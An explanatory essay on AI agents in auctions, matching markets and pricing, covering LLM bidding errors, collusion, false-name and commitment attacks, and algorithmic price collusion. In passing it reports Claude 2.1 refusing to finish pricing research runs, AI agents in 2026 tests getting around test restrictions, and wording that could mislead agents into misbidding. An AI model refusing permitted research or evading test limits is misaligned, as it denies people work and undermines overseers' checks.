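People often fail to follow these proofs. In the 1990s, Hal Varian, Google's longtime chief economist, agreed with critics that game theory took a "hyper-rational" view of human behaviour, but suggested that it might describe software agents well because they compute so much better than people. Varian quotes this remark in *AI and mechanism design* (2023) and adds that AI systems don't make slips from fatigue, though they can be brittle in unfamiliar settings.

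Early language models did not fit this description. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) had four models bid in second-price auctions with three bidders, each of whom valued the item at a random whole number of dollars from 0 to 49. The same models played students in markets that used deferred acceptance to match four students to four schools. Zhu and colleagues chose these models because they could follow the rules but still made mistakes.

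They also tested simpler versions of both rules. In an ascending clock auction, the price rises steadily while bidders decide whether to stay or leave. The last bidder left wins and pays the price at which the final rival dropped out. In the simpler matching rule, students answer one question at a time, such as whether school X is their favourite among those remaining, and a "yes" settles their place at once.

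| Model | Sealed bid, average error | Clock, average error | Full ranking, pairs in the wrong order | One question at a time, wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 | 5.8% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 | 7.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 | 1.0% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 | 2.6% | 1.4% |

The negative signs mean that the models bid too little on average. When people err, they usually bid too much. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a laboratory experiment by the economist Shengwu Li in which about half the bids were truthful and about 40% were too high.

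The models' stated plans help explain their errors. Zhu and colleagues asked them for a short plan before each bid, and the most common plan was to bid slightly below the item's value to keep a profit. That is sensible when winners pay their own bids, but not in a second-price auction. GPT-4o applied this rule of thumb regardless of the payment rule. It planned to bid below the item's value about equally often whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid, and it bid between 82% and 88% of that value under all three rules.

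### Making the honest choice obvious

Li's concept of obvious strategy-proofness explains why the clock auction is easier. A strategy is obviously best if, whenever a participant might depart from it, the worst result of following it is at least as good as the best result of departing.

Suppose Anna values a painting at 100 and the price in a rising-clock auction has reached 60. If she leaves now, she gains nothing. If she stays and plans to leave at 100, she gains nothing at worst. Once the price passes 100, staying can't bring her a profit. She never needs to think about her rivals. In a sealed second-price auction, bidding 100 also gains her nothing at worst, but a bid of 90 might win the painting for 5. To see that 100 is still the better bid, she has to compare the two bids against the same rival bids, case by case. *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness*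 (2016) explains that even people with limited reasoning ability may recognise that honesty is safe when it is obviously best.

The clock reduced the average underbid for all four models. Zhu and colleagues did not tell bidders when others left, so the improvement can't have come from extra information about rivals.

The evidence for asking students one question at a time is weaker. The first version of *Engineering Simplicity for LLM Agents* (May 2026) reported that this method made all four models perfectly honest. But its measure compared pairs of schools, and a student who gets a place after one answer leaves no pair to compare. The September revision counted individual decisions instead and found 16 errors in 194 for Claude and 3 in 210 for Gemma. These rates can't be compared directly with the error rates for full rankings. The method also makes honesty the obvious best strategy only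 when the schools' priority orders fit together in a particular way, and Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski proved in 2018 that no version of deferred acceptance does so in general.

Explaining the same procedure more clearly can reduce models' mistakes. When Zhu and colleagues told models that a rejection redirects an application and never eliminates it, the share of wrongly ordered pairs fell from 4.2% to 0.2%. In the sealed auction, telling models that their bid determines whether they win, not what they pay, cut the average size of the error from $3.20 to $1.95. Spelling out the possible outcomes cut it to $1.29. The two auction results narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for all twenty prompts tested.

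Encouraging the models to think strategically mostly made them worse at bidding and ranking. When Zhu and colleagues asked them to consider what the other bidders would do, the average auction error rose from $3.16 to $3.93. When the researchers asked them what the other students might expect of them, ranking errors rose from 4.2% to 9.1%. The extra reasoning seems to have gone into looking for an advantage that the rules had already removed.

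### What newer models do

Most of these errors had disappeared in the newer models that Zhu and colleagues tested, which were GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two GPT-5 models bid exactly their value, and the average error across all four was 3 cents under the ordinary description of the auction, so clearer explanations could reduce it very little.

One rewording still misled two of the models, although it correctly described the winner's payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids. Claude Sonnet 5 went from bidding its exact value to an average error of $8.70, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's average error rose from $0.12 to $2.24. Both GPT-5 models were unaffected. In many of its plans, Claude correctly derived the best bid for a different auction, one in which winners pay their own bids. With three bidders, that bid is two-thirds of the item's value. A seller who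 wanted agents to misbid could perhaps look for wording that has this effect, though Zhu and colleagues did not test a hostile seller.

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) reports a comparable test of matching rules with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Five agents applied to five others, as job seekers and companies, students and high schools, or parents and nurseries. Everyone knew everyone else's preferences, which should make it easiest to find a profitable lie.

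In the two settings that matched an earlier experiment with people, the models ranked honestly under deferred acceptance about 95% of the time, compared with about 55% for people. Theory predicts less honesty under a modified version of the rule that sometimes rewards lying. The models' rate did fall, to 87%, but people's rose to about 70%. Under the Boston rule, the models often lied, and the liars frequently got better places than they would have by ranking honestly.

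The agents did not always behave as theory predicts. Under top trading cycles, applicants can swap priorities and lying never helps, yet Gemini was honest only about 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-5.2 was less honest when the prompt described a job market than when it described schools, although the rules were the same. Some agents named the matching rule or its best strategy without being told either, so they may partly be recalling textbooks. That would also explain how an unfamiliar description could lead a strong model to the wrong formula.

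Varian's prediction now looks broadly right for the best models and familiar rules. Greater skill has made truthful rules work more as their designers intended, and has made rules that reward lying, such as the Boston mechanism, easier to exploit. Truthful rules are still vulnerable where they rely on assumptions unrelated to calculating the best bid.

### When the item's value is uncertain

The proof assumes that a bidder knows what the item is worth to her. Suppose instead that several companies survey an oil field separately and then bid for it. The company with the most optimistic survey tends to win, so winning suggests that its survey was too optimistic. A company that ignores this pays too much, which economists call the winner's curse.

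When an item has the same uncertain value for everyone, no bid in a second-price auction is best regardless of what rivals do, because the right bid depends on what they know and how they bid. A bidder who is better at predicting rivals therefore has an advantage again. From published experiments, Shah and colleagues estimate that people's average error in second-price auctions rises from about 6% of the correct bid to about 18% in this case.

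### Bidders who act together

Strategy-proofness protects only against participants who lie on their own. In the earlier example with items A and B, bidders 2 and 3 lose if everyone is honest. If they agree to bid 10 each for their items, their total of 20 beats bidder 1's 10, so they win. Without bidder 2, the others could get at most 10 in reported value, and they still get 10 with bidder 2 present because bidder 3 bid 10 for B. Bidder 2 therefore pays nothing, and by the same reasoning neither does bidder 3.

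| | Honest bids | Bidders 2 and 3 each bid 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Winner of A and B | Bidder 1 | Bidders 2 and 3 |
| Seller's revenue | 6 | 0 |
| True value of the allocation | 10 | 6 |

The agreement takes some trust. If bidder 3 bids 10 as agreed but bidder 2 bids her true value of 3, they still win and bidder 2 still pays nothing, but bidder 3 now pays 10 − 3 = 7 for an item worth 3. Bidder 2 is equally well off whether she bids honestly or tells the agreed lie, so she has no incentive of her own to break the promise or to keep it.

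Collusion over a single item is simpler. Suppose Anna values a painting at 100, Ben at 80 and an outsider at 30. If Ben stays away, Anna bids 100 as usual and pays 30 instead of 80, saving 50 that she can share with him. Ben can't profit by breaking the agreement, because Anna is still bidding 100 and he would have to pay that much to win. If winners paid their own bids, Anna would have to bid just over 30 to save as much, and Ben could then take the painting with a slightly higher bid.

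*Bidder collusion* (2006) finds that a ring of bidders that can't control its members' bids can still end all competition among them in a second-price auction, but not in a first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid. The second-price auction makes honest bidding the best choice for each bidder acting alone, but it offers less protection against collusion than a first-price auction.

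These schemes require bidders to coordinate, but they take little computation once the bidders know one another's values. An AI system that bid for both Anna and Ben would know both values and, like one that advises many voters, would already have a coalition in place. Whether it colluded would depend on what its developers and clients had told it to do. Agents that meet in repeated auctions may be able to collude without an explicit agreement.

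### One bidder under several names

A bidder who can pose as two people can collude without a partner. Suppose Farah, who wants the pair and values it at 6, replaces bidders 2 and 3. If she bids honestly, she loses to bidder 1's bid of 10. If she opens two accounts and bids 10 for A with one and 10 for B with the other, she wins both items and pays nothing. The organiser sees the same bids as before, but Farah has no partner who could break the agreement.

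*The effect of false-name bids in combinatorial auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2004) calls this kind of Sybil attack false-name bidding. It shows that VCG is vulnerable to it, and that no auction of packages can be proof against false names and also always allocate the items efficiently. A different payment formula therefore can't solve the problem unless the designer accepts some inefficiency or restricts the preferences bidders may have. The alternative is to check identities. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) points out that false identities are much easier to create in an online auction than at an auction house or in a sale of government leases.

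False names can also backfire. Suppose another bidder wants only A and values it at 8. Farah's two accounts still win with bids of 10 each, but the account that wins A now pays 8, the value the other bidder loses, so she Spends 8 on a pair worth 6 to her. She could have avoided this if she had known about the other bidder, so the attack requires some prediction as well as extra identities.

*Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* proves that a bidder can't gain from false names under VCG if the other bidders' combined valuation is submodular, which means that an extra item adds less value the more items they already have. Bidder 1 breaks this condition because A is worth nothing to him alone but adds 10 if he already has B. The condition holds when a seller offers identical items and each buyer values a second one no more than the first. It also holds for a single painting,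 so Anna can't lower her price by opening more accounts.

The condition applies to the rivals' combined valuation, which can fail it even if every rival values each extra item less than the last. A bidder may then profit from using false names. An organiser relying on this result therefore needs to know a good deal about demand. Agents that can pass for people make identity checks more important, but they don't change which auctions are vulnerable.

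### Binding commitments before the auction

The proof also assumes that rivals' bids don't depend on a bidder's own commitments. *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) studies what happens when bidders can publish programs that bid for them and can't be changed afterwards. The title refers to Heinrich von Stackelberg's model of markets in which a dominant firm moves first and the others respond.

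Suppose a seller offers two identical items. Rosa values one at 80, Sam at 50 and Tim at 30. In a truthful auction, the two highest bidders win and both pay the third-highest bid, so Rosa and Sam pay 30 each. Rosa gains 50, Sam gains 20 and the seller receives 60.

Before the auction, Rosa publishes a program that will bid two cents if Sam and Tim both bind themselves to bid one cent, and will bid normally otherwise. If they accept, Rosa is certain to win one item, and Sam and Tim draw lots for the other. Sam then has a half chance of getting an item he values at 50 for almost nothing. That is worth about 25 to him, more than the 20 he would gain in the ordinary auction. Tim also has a half chance of winning, where before he had none. Both accept, and the seller's revenue falls from 60 to two cents.

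Sam would have refused if he had valued the item at more than 60, since he would then gain more from the ordinary auction than from a half chance. With many buyers, the leader can promise items to those with the highest values and let the rest draw lots. If n buyers compete for m items and the leader guarantees items to k of them, including herself, another buyer will accept the lottery when

v / p < (n − k) / (n − m),

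where v is the buyer's value and p is the ordinary auction price. The attack therefore works best when values are close together and there aren't many more buyers than items. This assumes that buyers don't mind risk. A cautious buyer might prefer a certain purchase to the lottery.

Even Tim, who would normally lose, can lead an attack. He commits to bidding 51 unless the others agree to let him have one item and draw lots between themselves for the other. If they refuse and bid honestly, Sam gets nothing and Rosa pays 50, for a gain of 30. The lottery is worth 25 to Sam and 40 to Rosa, so both give in. Carrying out the threat would mean Tim paying 50 for an item worth 30 to him, so it works only because he can't withdraw it.

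Here a strategist needs the ability to make binding commitments and enough knowledge of other buyers' values to make an offer they will accept. *Optimal commitments in auctions with incomplete information* (2015) notes that, in general, the ability to commit never leaves the leader worse off than in a Nash equilibrium. Varian makes the related point that a threat to destroy both sides is more believable from an AI than from a person, because the AI's owner can build another.

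Landis and Schwartzbach proved that this kind of attack works in theory on second-price auctions, auctions where winners pay their own bids, and Ethereum's fee system, in which users of the cryptocurrency network bid for space in the next block of transactions. Blockchains suit these attacks because pending bids are public and users can publish programs that bind them. Elsewhere, reputation or a deposit that a bidder would forfeit could bind the bidder instead. But the attacks work only if the other buyers notice the offer, understand it and respond before the sale. This would be difficult for people bidding for paintings, and easier for agents that can read one another's code.

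### Auctioneers who cheat

In a sealed second-price auction, the auctioneer sees every bid. If Anna bids 100 and the next-highest bid is 80, he can invent a bid of 99 and charge her 99, and she can't tell that the bid was fake. If she expects this, she should bid as if she had to pay her own bid, so the auction is no longer truthful in practice.

Economists Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li call an auction credible if the auctioneer does best by following its stated rules. According to *Bayesian and Randomized Clock Auctions* (2022), their main result for the sale of one item is that the ascending clock is the only revenue-maximising auction that is both credible and strategy-proof.

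The clock auction deters fake bids because the auctioneer doesn't know how high the last bidder will go. Suppose he believes that Anna's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and Ben drops out at 80. He can sell to Anna for 80. If he pretends that someone else is still bidding and lets the price rise to 90, there is an even chance that Anna drops out first and he sells nothing, so his expected revenue falls to 45. If Ben dropped out below 50, the auctioneer would gain by pushing the price up to 50, so the version of the auction that earns him the most sets a minimum price of 50 in advance.

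An auctioneer can cheat in the sealed auction just by seeing the bids and altering them undetected, but in the clock auction he needs to predict how much a bidder will pay. If he could tell from Anna's past purchases that she would pay up to 100, he could invent a rival who drops out at 99. Better strategists on the selling side could therefore weaken the clock's protection even if every bidder were honest. Bidders' agents would have a reason to keep the bidders' limits secret from the auction platform, and the clock auction at least doesn't require the winner to reveal hers.

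All these attacks still take place through bids, commitments or the auctioneer's handling of them. But in 2026, AI agents in some tests got around the tests' restrictions. No proof about the best bid can protect an auction from an agent that can alter the software running it.

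## Do pricing algorithms learn to collude without being told to?

Most shops post a price instead of holding an auction, and no rule makes an honest price the seller's best choice. Buyers rely on competition to protect them, because a seller who charges too much loses customers to a cheaper rival. Tacit collusion, as between the two petrol stations described earlier, removes that protection. If pricing software can learn to collude this way by trial and error, competition may protect buyers less as more firms use such software.

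### When undercutting doesn't pay

Suppose a seller earns π_C per period while everyone keeps prices high. If she undercuts, she earns π_D for one period, and then her rivals cut their prices for good and she earns only the competitive profit, π_N. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the value to her today of a dollar of profit next period. It reflects interest and the chance that the market will disappear.

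Keeping the price high is worth π_C + δπ_C + δ²π_C + …, which adds up to π_C/(1 − δ). Undercutting is worth π_D + δπ_N/(1 − δ). The first is at least as large as the second when

δ ≥ (π_D − π_C) / (π_D − π_N).

The petrol stations earned 50 a day at high prices, 90 on the day of a price cut and 10 a day afterwards, so δ must be at least 40/80, or 0.5, for the high prices to last.

Collusion is harder to sustain with more sellers because each has a smaller share of the profit to lose. Suppose n sellers offer the same product and split a monopoly profit of 100 equally each period. A seller who undercuts slightly takes almost all of it for one period, and then nobody earns anything in the price war that follows. Collusion is therefore sustainable only if the discount factor δ is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.8 for five.

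Sellers who can change their prices every day meet this condition easily. At an interest rate of 5% a year, δ is about 0.9999 per day, which in theory would let about 7,500 sellers keep prices high. Even with a 1% chance each day that the market closes for good, the limit would be about 100 sellers.

So impatience rarely keeps prices low. Sellers first have to settle, without discussing it, on one of the many prices that would satisfy the condition. They also have to notice when someone cheats. If a station's sales drop one week, the cause could be a rival's secret discount or bad weather, and a price war over bad weather costs every station money.

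People seem to find tacit collusion harder in larger groups. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, cite Potters and Suetens's 2013 review of laboratory experiments, which found that tacit collusion was common with two sellers, rare with three and almost unknown with four or more. Some later experiments had less clear results, and in a few, three or four people kept prices well above the competitive level. The discount factor δ needed to sustain collusion rises only from 0.5 with two sellers to 0.75 with four, so the decline in collusion probably has more to do with coordination than with patience.

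### How Q-learning sets a price

Most research on pricing algorithms uses Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a table of estimates. In a market with two sellers, each row of the table is a pair of prices they could have charged last period, and each column is a price the algorithm could charge now. Each cell holds an estimate of the long-run profit from charging that price after that pair. With 15 possible prices, the table has 225 rows and 3,375 cells.

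After each period, the algorithm updates the one cell it has just used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the new situation).

The learning rate α sets how much weight the latest experience gets. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95 and a cell holds 800. The algorithm charges that cell's price, earns 50 and arrives in a situation where its best cell holds 900. The cell's new estimate is 0.85 × 800 + 0.15 × (50 + 0.95 × 900), or about 816. The other 3,374 cells don't change.

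The algorithm either charges the price with the highest estimate or picks one at random to find out what happens. Random picks become rarer over time. In the main experiment by Calvano and colleagues, the chance of a random price fell from about 67% after 100,000 periods to 2% after a million.

Nothing in this procedure refers to collusion, or even to rivals. But if a price cut leads the rival to cut its price too, the next few periods bring in less profit, and the updates gradually lower the value in the cell for the original cut. An algorithm can therefore learn to avoid undercutting without representing why it fails. A single Q-learner in a stable environment will, under certain conditions, eventually find the best strategy, but two learning at the same time have no such guarantee, because each keeps changing the other's environment.

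### The experiment that started the debate

Calvano and colleagues let two Q-learners compete in a simulated market for slightly different products. The amount seller i sells depends on both prices through a standard formula known as logit demand:

qᵢ = e^((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1).

The 1 at the end stands for customers who buy from neither seller. Under this formula, a seller that slightly undercuts the other gains some customers rather than the whole market. Each unit costs 1 to make. In the one-period Nash equilibrium, both sellers charge about 1.47 and earn 0.22 per period. If they acted as a monopoly, they would charge about 1.92 and earn 0.34 each. The best one-period cut from the monopoly price earns about 0.41, so the condition above requires a δ of at least about 0.4. Calvano and colleagues set it at 0.95.

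They measured the result as a profit gain, where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit. Across 10,000 combinations of learning settings, with 1,000 runs for each, the average gain was between 70% and 90%. In the main experiment it was 85%, so each seller earned about 0.32 per period. With more sellers the gain fell, but apparently more slowly than it does with people:

| Sellers | Lowest δ that sustains collusion (identical products) | People in the laboratory, 2013 review | Q-learners' profit gain |
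|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | frequent | 85% |
| 3 | 0.67 | rare | 64% |
| 4 | 0.75 | almost never | 56% |

High prices alone don't prove collusion, since two badly programmed sellers could both overcharge by mistake. Calvano and colleagues therefore tested conditions under which collusion could not work. When they lowered δ to 0.35, which gave future profits little weight, the gain fell to 16%. Up to about 12 points of that could come from the coarse list of prices, which did not include the exact competitive price. Algorithms that could not remember past prices, and so could not respond to a price cut, also earned little more than the competitive profit.

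The researchers' best-known test was a forced price cut. Once two algorithms' strategies had stopped changing, the researchers made one algorithm charge the price that would earn it the most in a single period, then let it return to its learned strategy. The rival cut its own price in the next period, and over several more periods both prices climbed back to their earlier levels. If both sellers had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival typically dropped to about 1.54. The rival's response made the cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

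After a small forced price cut, both algorithms' prices fell further than the cut before recovering. Calvano and colleagues argued that a punishment would produce this overshoot, but a system drifting back to its resting point would not. They concluded that the algorithms had learned to collude tacitly, without instruction or communication.

### Nearly a century of hourly prices

The algorithms learned this slowly. With mid-range settings, their strategies took 850,000 periods on average to stop changing, or 97 years if a period is an hour. Profits began to rise well before then, but still far too slowly for most businesses.

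*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) tested a faster method, soft actor-critic, in the same market. It replaces the table with neural networks, so an observation about one price also changes the estimates for nearby prices. Some pairs reached high prices supported by punishment within about 50,000 periods, or about six years of hourly prices. But the average profit gain was about 30%, less than the 40% that two sellers would get by choosing prices at random.

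Frick also repeated the forced price cut, and it was unprofitable in 36% of tests. But it was unprofitable in 41% of tests after only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level, so the 36% figure is weaker evidence of collusion than it may appear. When the cut was profitable, the gain was usually only a few hundredths of a percent.

A firm could avoid the wait by training its algorithm in a simulation first. Calvano and colleagues tested this by swapping partners among algorithms that had already learned to keep prices high. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time. For a firm, that would still mean tens of thousands of periods of real sales, and it can't assume that its rivals trained in the same kind of simulation.

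### How much depends on the design

Small changes to the algorithms can strongly affect whether they learn to collude. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that short-sighted algorithms charged competitive prices if, after each period, they worked out what every other price would have earned. Ordinary Q-learning updates only its estimate for the price it charged, so an estimate that is wrongly low can stay low because the algorithm stops trying that price. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the algorithms in that study explored mechanically, and that algorithms that explore at random do learn to collude.

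The number of available prices also matters. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, used an index that is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. The index averaged 0.64 with 15 possible prices and 0.23 with 200. They kept the amount of training the same, so the algorithms with 200 prices had far less experience of each one. Calvano and colleagues still found a profit gain of 70% with 100 prices.

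Most simulations also have both sellers change their prices at the same time, which rarely happens in real markets. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) had each seller update its price at its own random times. For algorithms without memory, high prices disappeared when the sellers' update times were mostly independent. Algorithms given only their rival's average price since their own last update colluded only when the update times were closely matched. But algorithms given the rival's current price kept prices high regardless of timing, and on many websites any seller can look up a rival's current price.

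It is also unclear how many firms use Q-learning. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) cites evidence that some companies use algorithms from this family, while *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) finds no evidence that Q-learning is widespread in pricing. Both could be right, since firms seldom disclose what software they use.

Results conflict on how readily more advanced algorithms collude. One popular method, DQN, estimates the Q-learning table with a neural network. Another, PPO, adjusts the pricing strategy directly. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that both settled closer to the competitive price than ordinary Q-learning did, and that a PPO seller facing a DQN seller was even less likely to collude. *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024) reports that the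 same two methods could produce prices above the competitive level.

The choice of market model may explain some of the disagreement. *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared several algorithms in three market models. Ordinary Q-learning raised concerns about collusion in all three, but under logit demand the newer methods sometimes colluded and sometimes competed. Frick adds that PPO can reach a profit gain above 80% in about 5,000 periods, but only by charging a high price whatever the rival does. A rival that noticed this could easily exploit it.

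### Punishment or faulty learning?

Two algorithms can also end up with high prices because they underestimate what a price cut would earn. Suppose two petrol stations each use an algorithm that has no memory of past prices and tracks only how much "high" and "low" have earned so far. When both happen to charge the high price, both earn 50 and their estimates for "high" rise. When both charge the low price, both earn 10 and their estimates for "low" fall. If they move together often enough, each will estimate that a low price earns about 10, although a station that switched to the low price alone would earn 90 that day. Banchio and Mantegazza call this effect spontaneous coupling. It involves no punishment, because that would require a memory of what the other station did.

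Calvano's algorithms have memory and responded to the forced price cut, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso question whether that response was a punishment. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the same market, switched off learning and repeated the test. The one-period cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, close to what Calvano and colleagues had found. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then ran further tests on the same pairs.

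First, they forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level. A higher price helps the rival, yet in 960 of the pairs the rival responded by cutting its price, typically from 1.78 to about 1.51, before both returned to normal. Epivent and Lambin had found the same thing earlier. In 914 pairs, all 225 possible situations eventually led back to the same prices or the same cycle of prices, so these pairs would have returned to normal after any disturbance.

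They also matched each algorithm with a scripted seller that charged a high price until the algorithm undercut it, and the competitive price forever afterwards. An algorithm that had learned to avoid punishment should not have undercut this seller, but 77% did so within four periods and permanently lost the high prices.

Finally, they calculated the best possible plan against each rival's learned strategy, allowing for all the rival's reactions. This plan would have raised a seller's profit by 17.5% on average. Both algorithms were already playing as well as they could in only one of the 1,024 pairs, whereas Calvano and colleagues had reported such an equilibrium in about half of theirs. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier check missed plans with several steps because it covered only a single price change followed by a return to the learned strategy. When they retrained five pairs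 with Calvano's stopping rule, the best plan would still have raised profit by 10.4%.

The forced price rise is the least damaging of these results. A rule that punishes every unexpected price would still make undercutting unprofitable, even if no human cartel would use it. The profitable plan is a bigger problem, because collusion is stable only if no seller can gain by leaving it.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, reach a more traditional conclusion about Q-learners, partly because they use a less demanding standard for enforcement. They forced price cuts in one copy of a simulated market and compared it with an identical copy without the cuts. A seller interested only in its current profit would respond by lowering its own price by 29% to 44% of the original cut. The Q-learners lowered theirs by 130% of it, and the original cut lost money. Tran and Yu count any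 such response as enforcement, whatever rule produces it.

The two teams mostly agree about what Q-learners do. The algorithms' responses deter a one-period price cut, but not a seller who can plan further ahead. The high prices in these simulations therefore depend partly on the sellers being poor strategists. A better strategist might profitably undercut them and bring prices down, at least until the rival learned to respond. Two better strategists might learn punishments that no plan could get around. We can't tell from these experiments which is more likely, because Lopes de Moraes and De Losso held the rival's strategy fixed.

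### High prices without threats

If algorithms could collude only through threats, sellers could prevent collusion by using algorithms that can't make them. A no-regret learner seems to qualify. Over time, its average profit comes to match what it would have earned from the best single fixed price, given the prices its rival actually charged. It achieves this by shifting towards prices that would have done well so far. It doesn't account for how the rival would have reacted to a different price, so it can't learn to reward or punish.

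A stricter version, a no-swap-regret learner, also ensures that it couldn't have done better by replacing every use of one price with another, such as charging 8 whenever it had charged 10. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*, computer scientist Jason Hartline and two students showed in 2024 that prices end up competitive when all sellers use such algorithms.

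The guarantee fails if just one seller uses a different strategy. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies a no-regret learner facing a rival that draws its prices at random from a fixed distribution. The rival never reacts, so it can't make threats, yet prices can approach the monopoly level.

For example, two shops sell the same item, which costs them nothing. Each day one customer, who will pay up to 100, buys from the cheaper shop. Ordinary competition would push the price close to zero. But suppose shop B tosses a coin every morning to decide whether to charge 100 or 49, while shop A sets its price with a no-regret learning algorithm.

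- If A charges 99, it makes the sale on half the days and averages 49.50.
- If A charges 48, it makes the sale every day and earns 48.
- Any price from 50 to 98 wins on the same days as 99 but earns less.

A's best fixed price is therefore 99, and the learner comes to charge it almost every day. B makes the sale whenever it charges 49, and takes in an average of 24.50 a day. The customer pays 74 on average, although neither shop has threatened the other or agreed to anything.

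B can do better by spreading its lower prices over a wide range instead of always using 49. In this example, B's best mix is to charge 100 on about 37% of days, and both shops then earn an average of about 37 a day. B has to charge 100 often enough to keep A's price high, because if B charged 98 every day, A would learn to charge 97 and B would sell nothing.

The two strategies can form an equilibrium, in which the sellers earn nearly the same amount and neither would gain by changing its algorithm alone. Quanta reports that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, who found this, had first expected A's owner to notice that B was taking advantage and switch to another algorithm. The result holds whenever B's strategy earns at least as much as random pricing would, so B doesn't need exactly the right probabilities.

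Hartline objects that collusion must be a two-way arrangement, and here one seller has only followed its learning rule. That seems fair as a point about the word "collusion", but it doesn't help the customer. Q-learning can have a similar effect. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) derives conditions under which Q-learners keep charging a high price in every situation, and other conditions under which they punish a price cut. An observer who sees only the prices may not be able to tell these cases apart.

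### German petrol stations

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, which have had to report every price change to a public database in real time since 2013. Pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied how stations' margins (the pump price minus the wholesale price) changed.

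No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers inferred it from behaviour. Two of them describe the method in an article with the same title, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023). For each station, they looked for the week in which each of four habits changed most sharply:

- how many times a day it changed its price;
- how quickly it responded to rivals' price changes;
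- how it responded to changes in the price of crude oil;
- how it responded to local weather.

They classed a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in mid-2017, when the software was becoming available.

Stations that adopted the software might have had higher margins anyway, perhaps because they had better managers. To allow for this, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted it as a sign that the brand's headquarters supported it, since a decision at headquarters should not depend on one station's circumstances. By this estimate, adoption raised margins by about 15%.

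Margins rose only at stations with local competitors. If the software had raised margins just by predicting demand or wholesale costs better, stations without competitors should have benefited too. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software. Clark and Ershov put that increase at almost 40% compared with markets where no station adopted, while Frick gives the study's figure as almost a third.

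These figures depend somewhat on how one identifies adopters. In an earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) used three markers instead of four, classed about 30% of stations as adopters and estimated an overall increase of 9%. But their estimate for two-station markets where both stations adopted was 38%, close to the later figure.

In that draft, margins started to rise only about a year after both stations in a market had adopted pricing algorithms, which could mean that the algorithms needed time to learn. But Frick notes that the stations changed their prices about once an hour on average, so a year is fewer than 9,000 periods. That is about a hundredth of what Calvano's algorithms needed, so the stations were probably not training anything like Calvano's Q-learners from scratch. Commercial programs start with historical data, which may explain the shorter learning time. Several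 stations in a market may also have used the same supplier, and its software may have linked their prices more directly. Nobody outside the industry knows which programs the stations used, and Assad and colleagues say they know of no direct evidence that any company behaved anticompetitively.

The stations' reactions look somewhat like enforcement. Once all the stations in a market had adopted pricing algorithms, a station became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of its own. Its response to price rises did not change, whereas the simulated Q-learners reacted to both rises and cuts. But as Tran and Yu point out, prices also move together when each firm is only maximising its current profit. To distinguish this from enforcement, researchers would have to force a station to cut its price and compare it with an identical station that had not. They can't do that in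 a real market, but they can with simulated sellers, including language models that set prices.

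## Do language-model sellers collude, and does anyone enforce it?

A Q-learner has to try out prices for hundreds of thousands of periods before it can price well, whereas a large language model can start as soon as its owner describes the job in plain English, shows it recent prices and sales, and asks what to charge. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports the experiment that most later work builds on. GPT-4 set the prices for both sellers in the simulated market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learners, where the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92.

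Fish and colleagues told each model to maximise its user's long-run profit. Every period, it received both sellers' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written to itself. The researchers didn't give it the demand formula or tell it whether its rival was a person or a program, and it couldn't send messages. They chose GPT-4 after a test without a competitor, in which it found the most profitable price within 100 periods in all three runs. None of the four other models did so in any run. Claude 2.1 refused to finish two of its three runs, in one case because the advice might help someone manipulate prices.

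They then ran 21 two-seller markets with each of two prompts. One prompt repeated that profit was the goal, and the other pointed out that a seller who charges less than its competitor usually sells more. Neither mentioned collusion or price wars. After 300 periods, prices were above the competitive level under both prompts, but they were higher under the first, where the sellers' combined profit came close to that of a monopoly.

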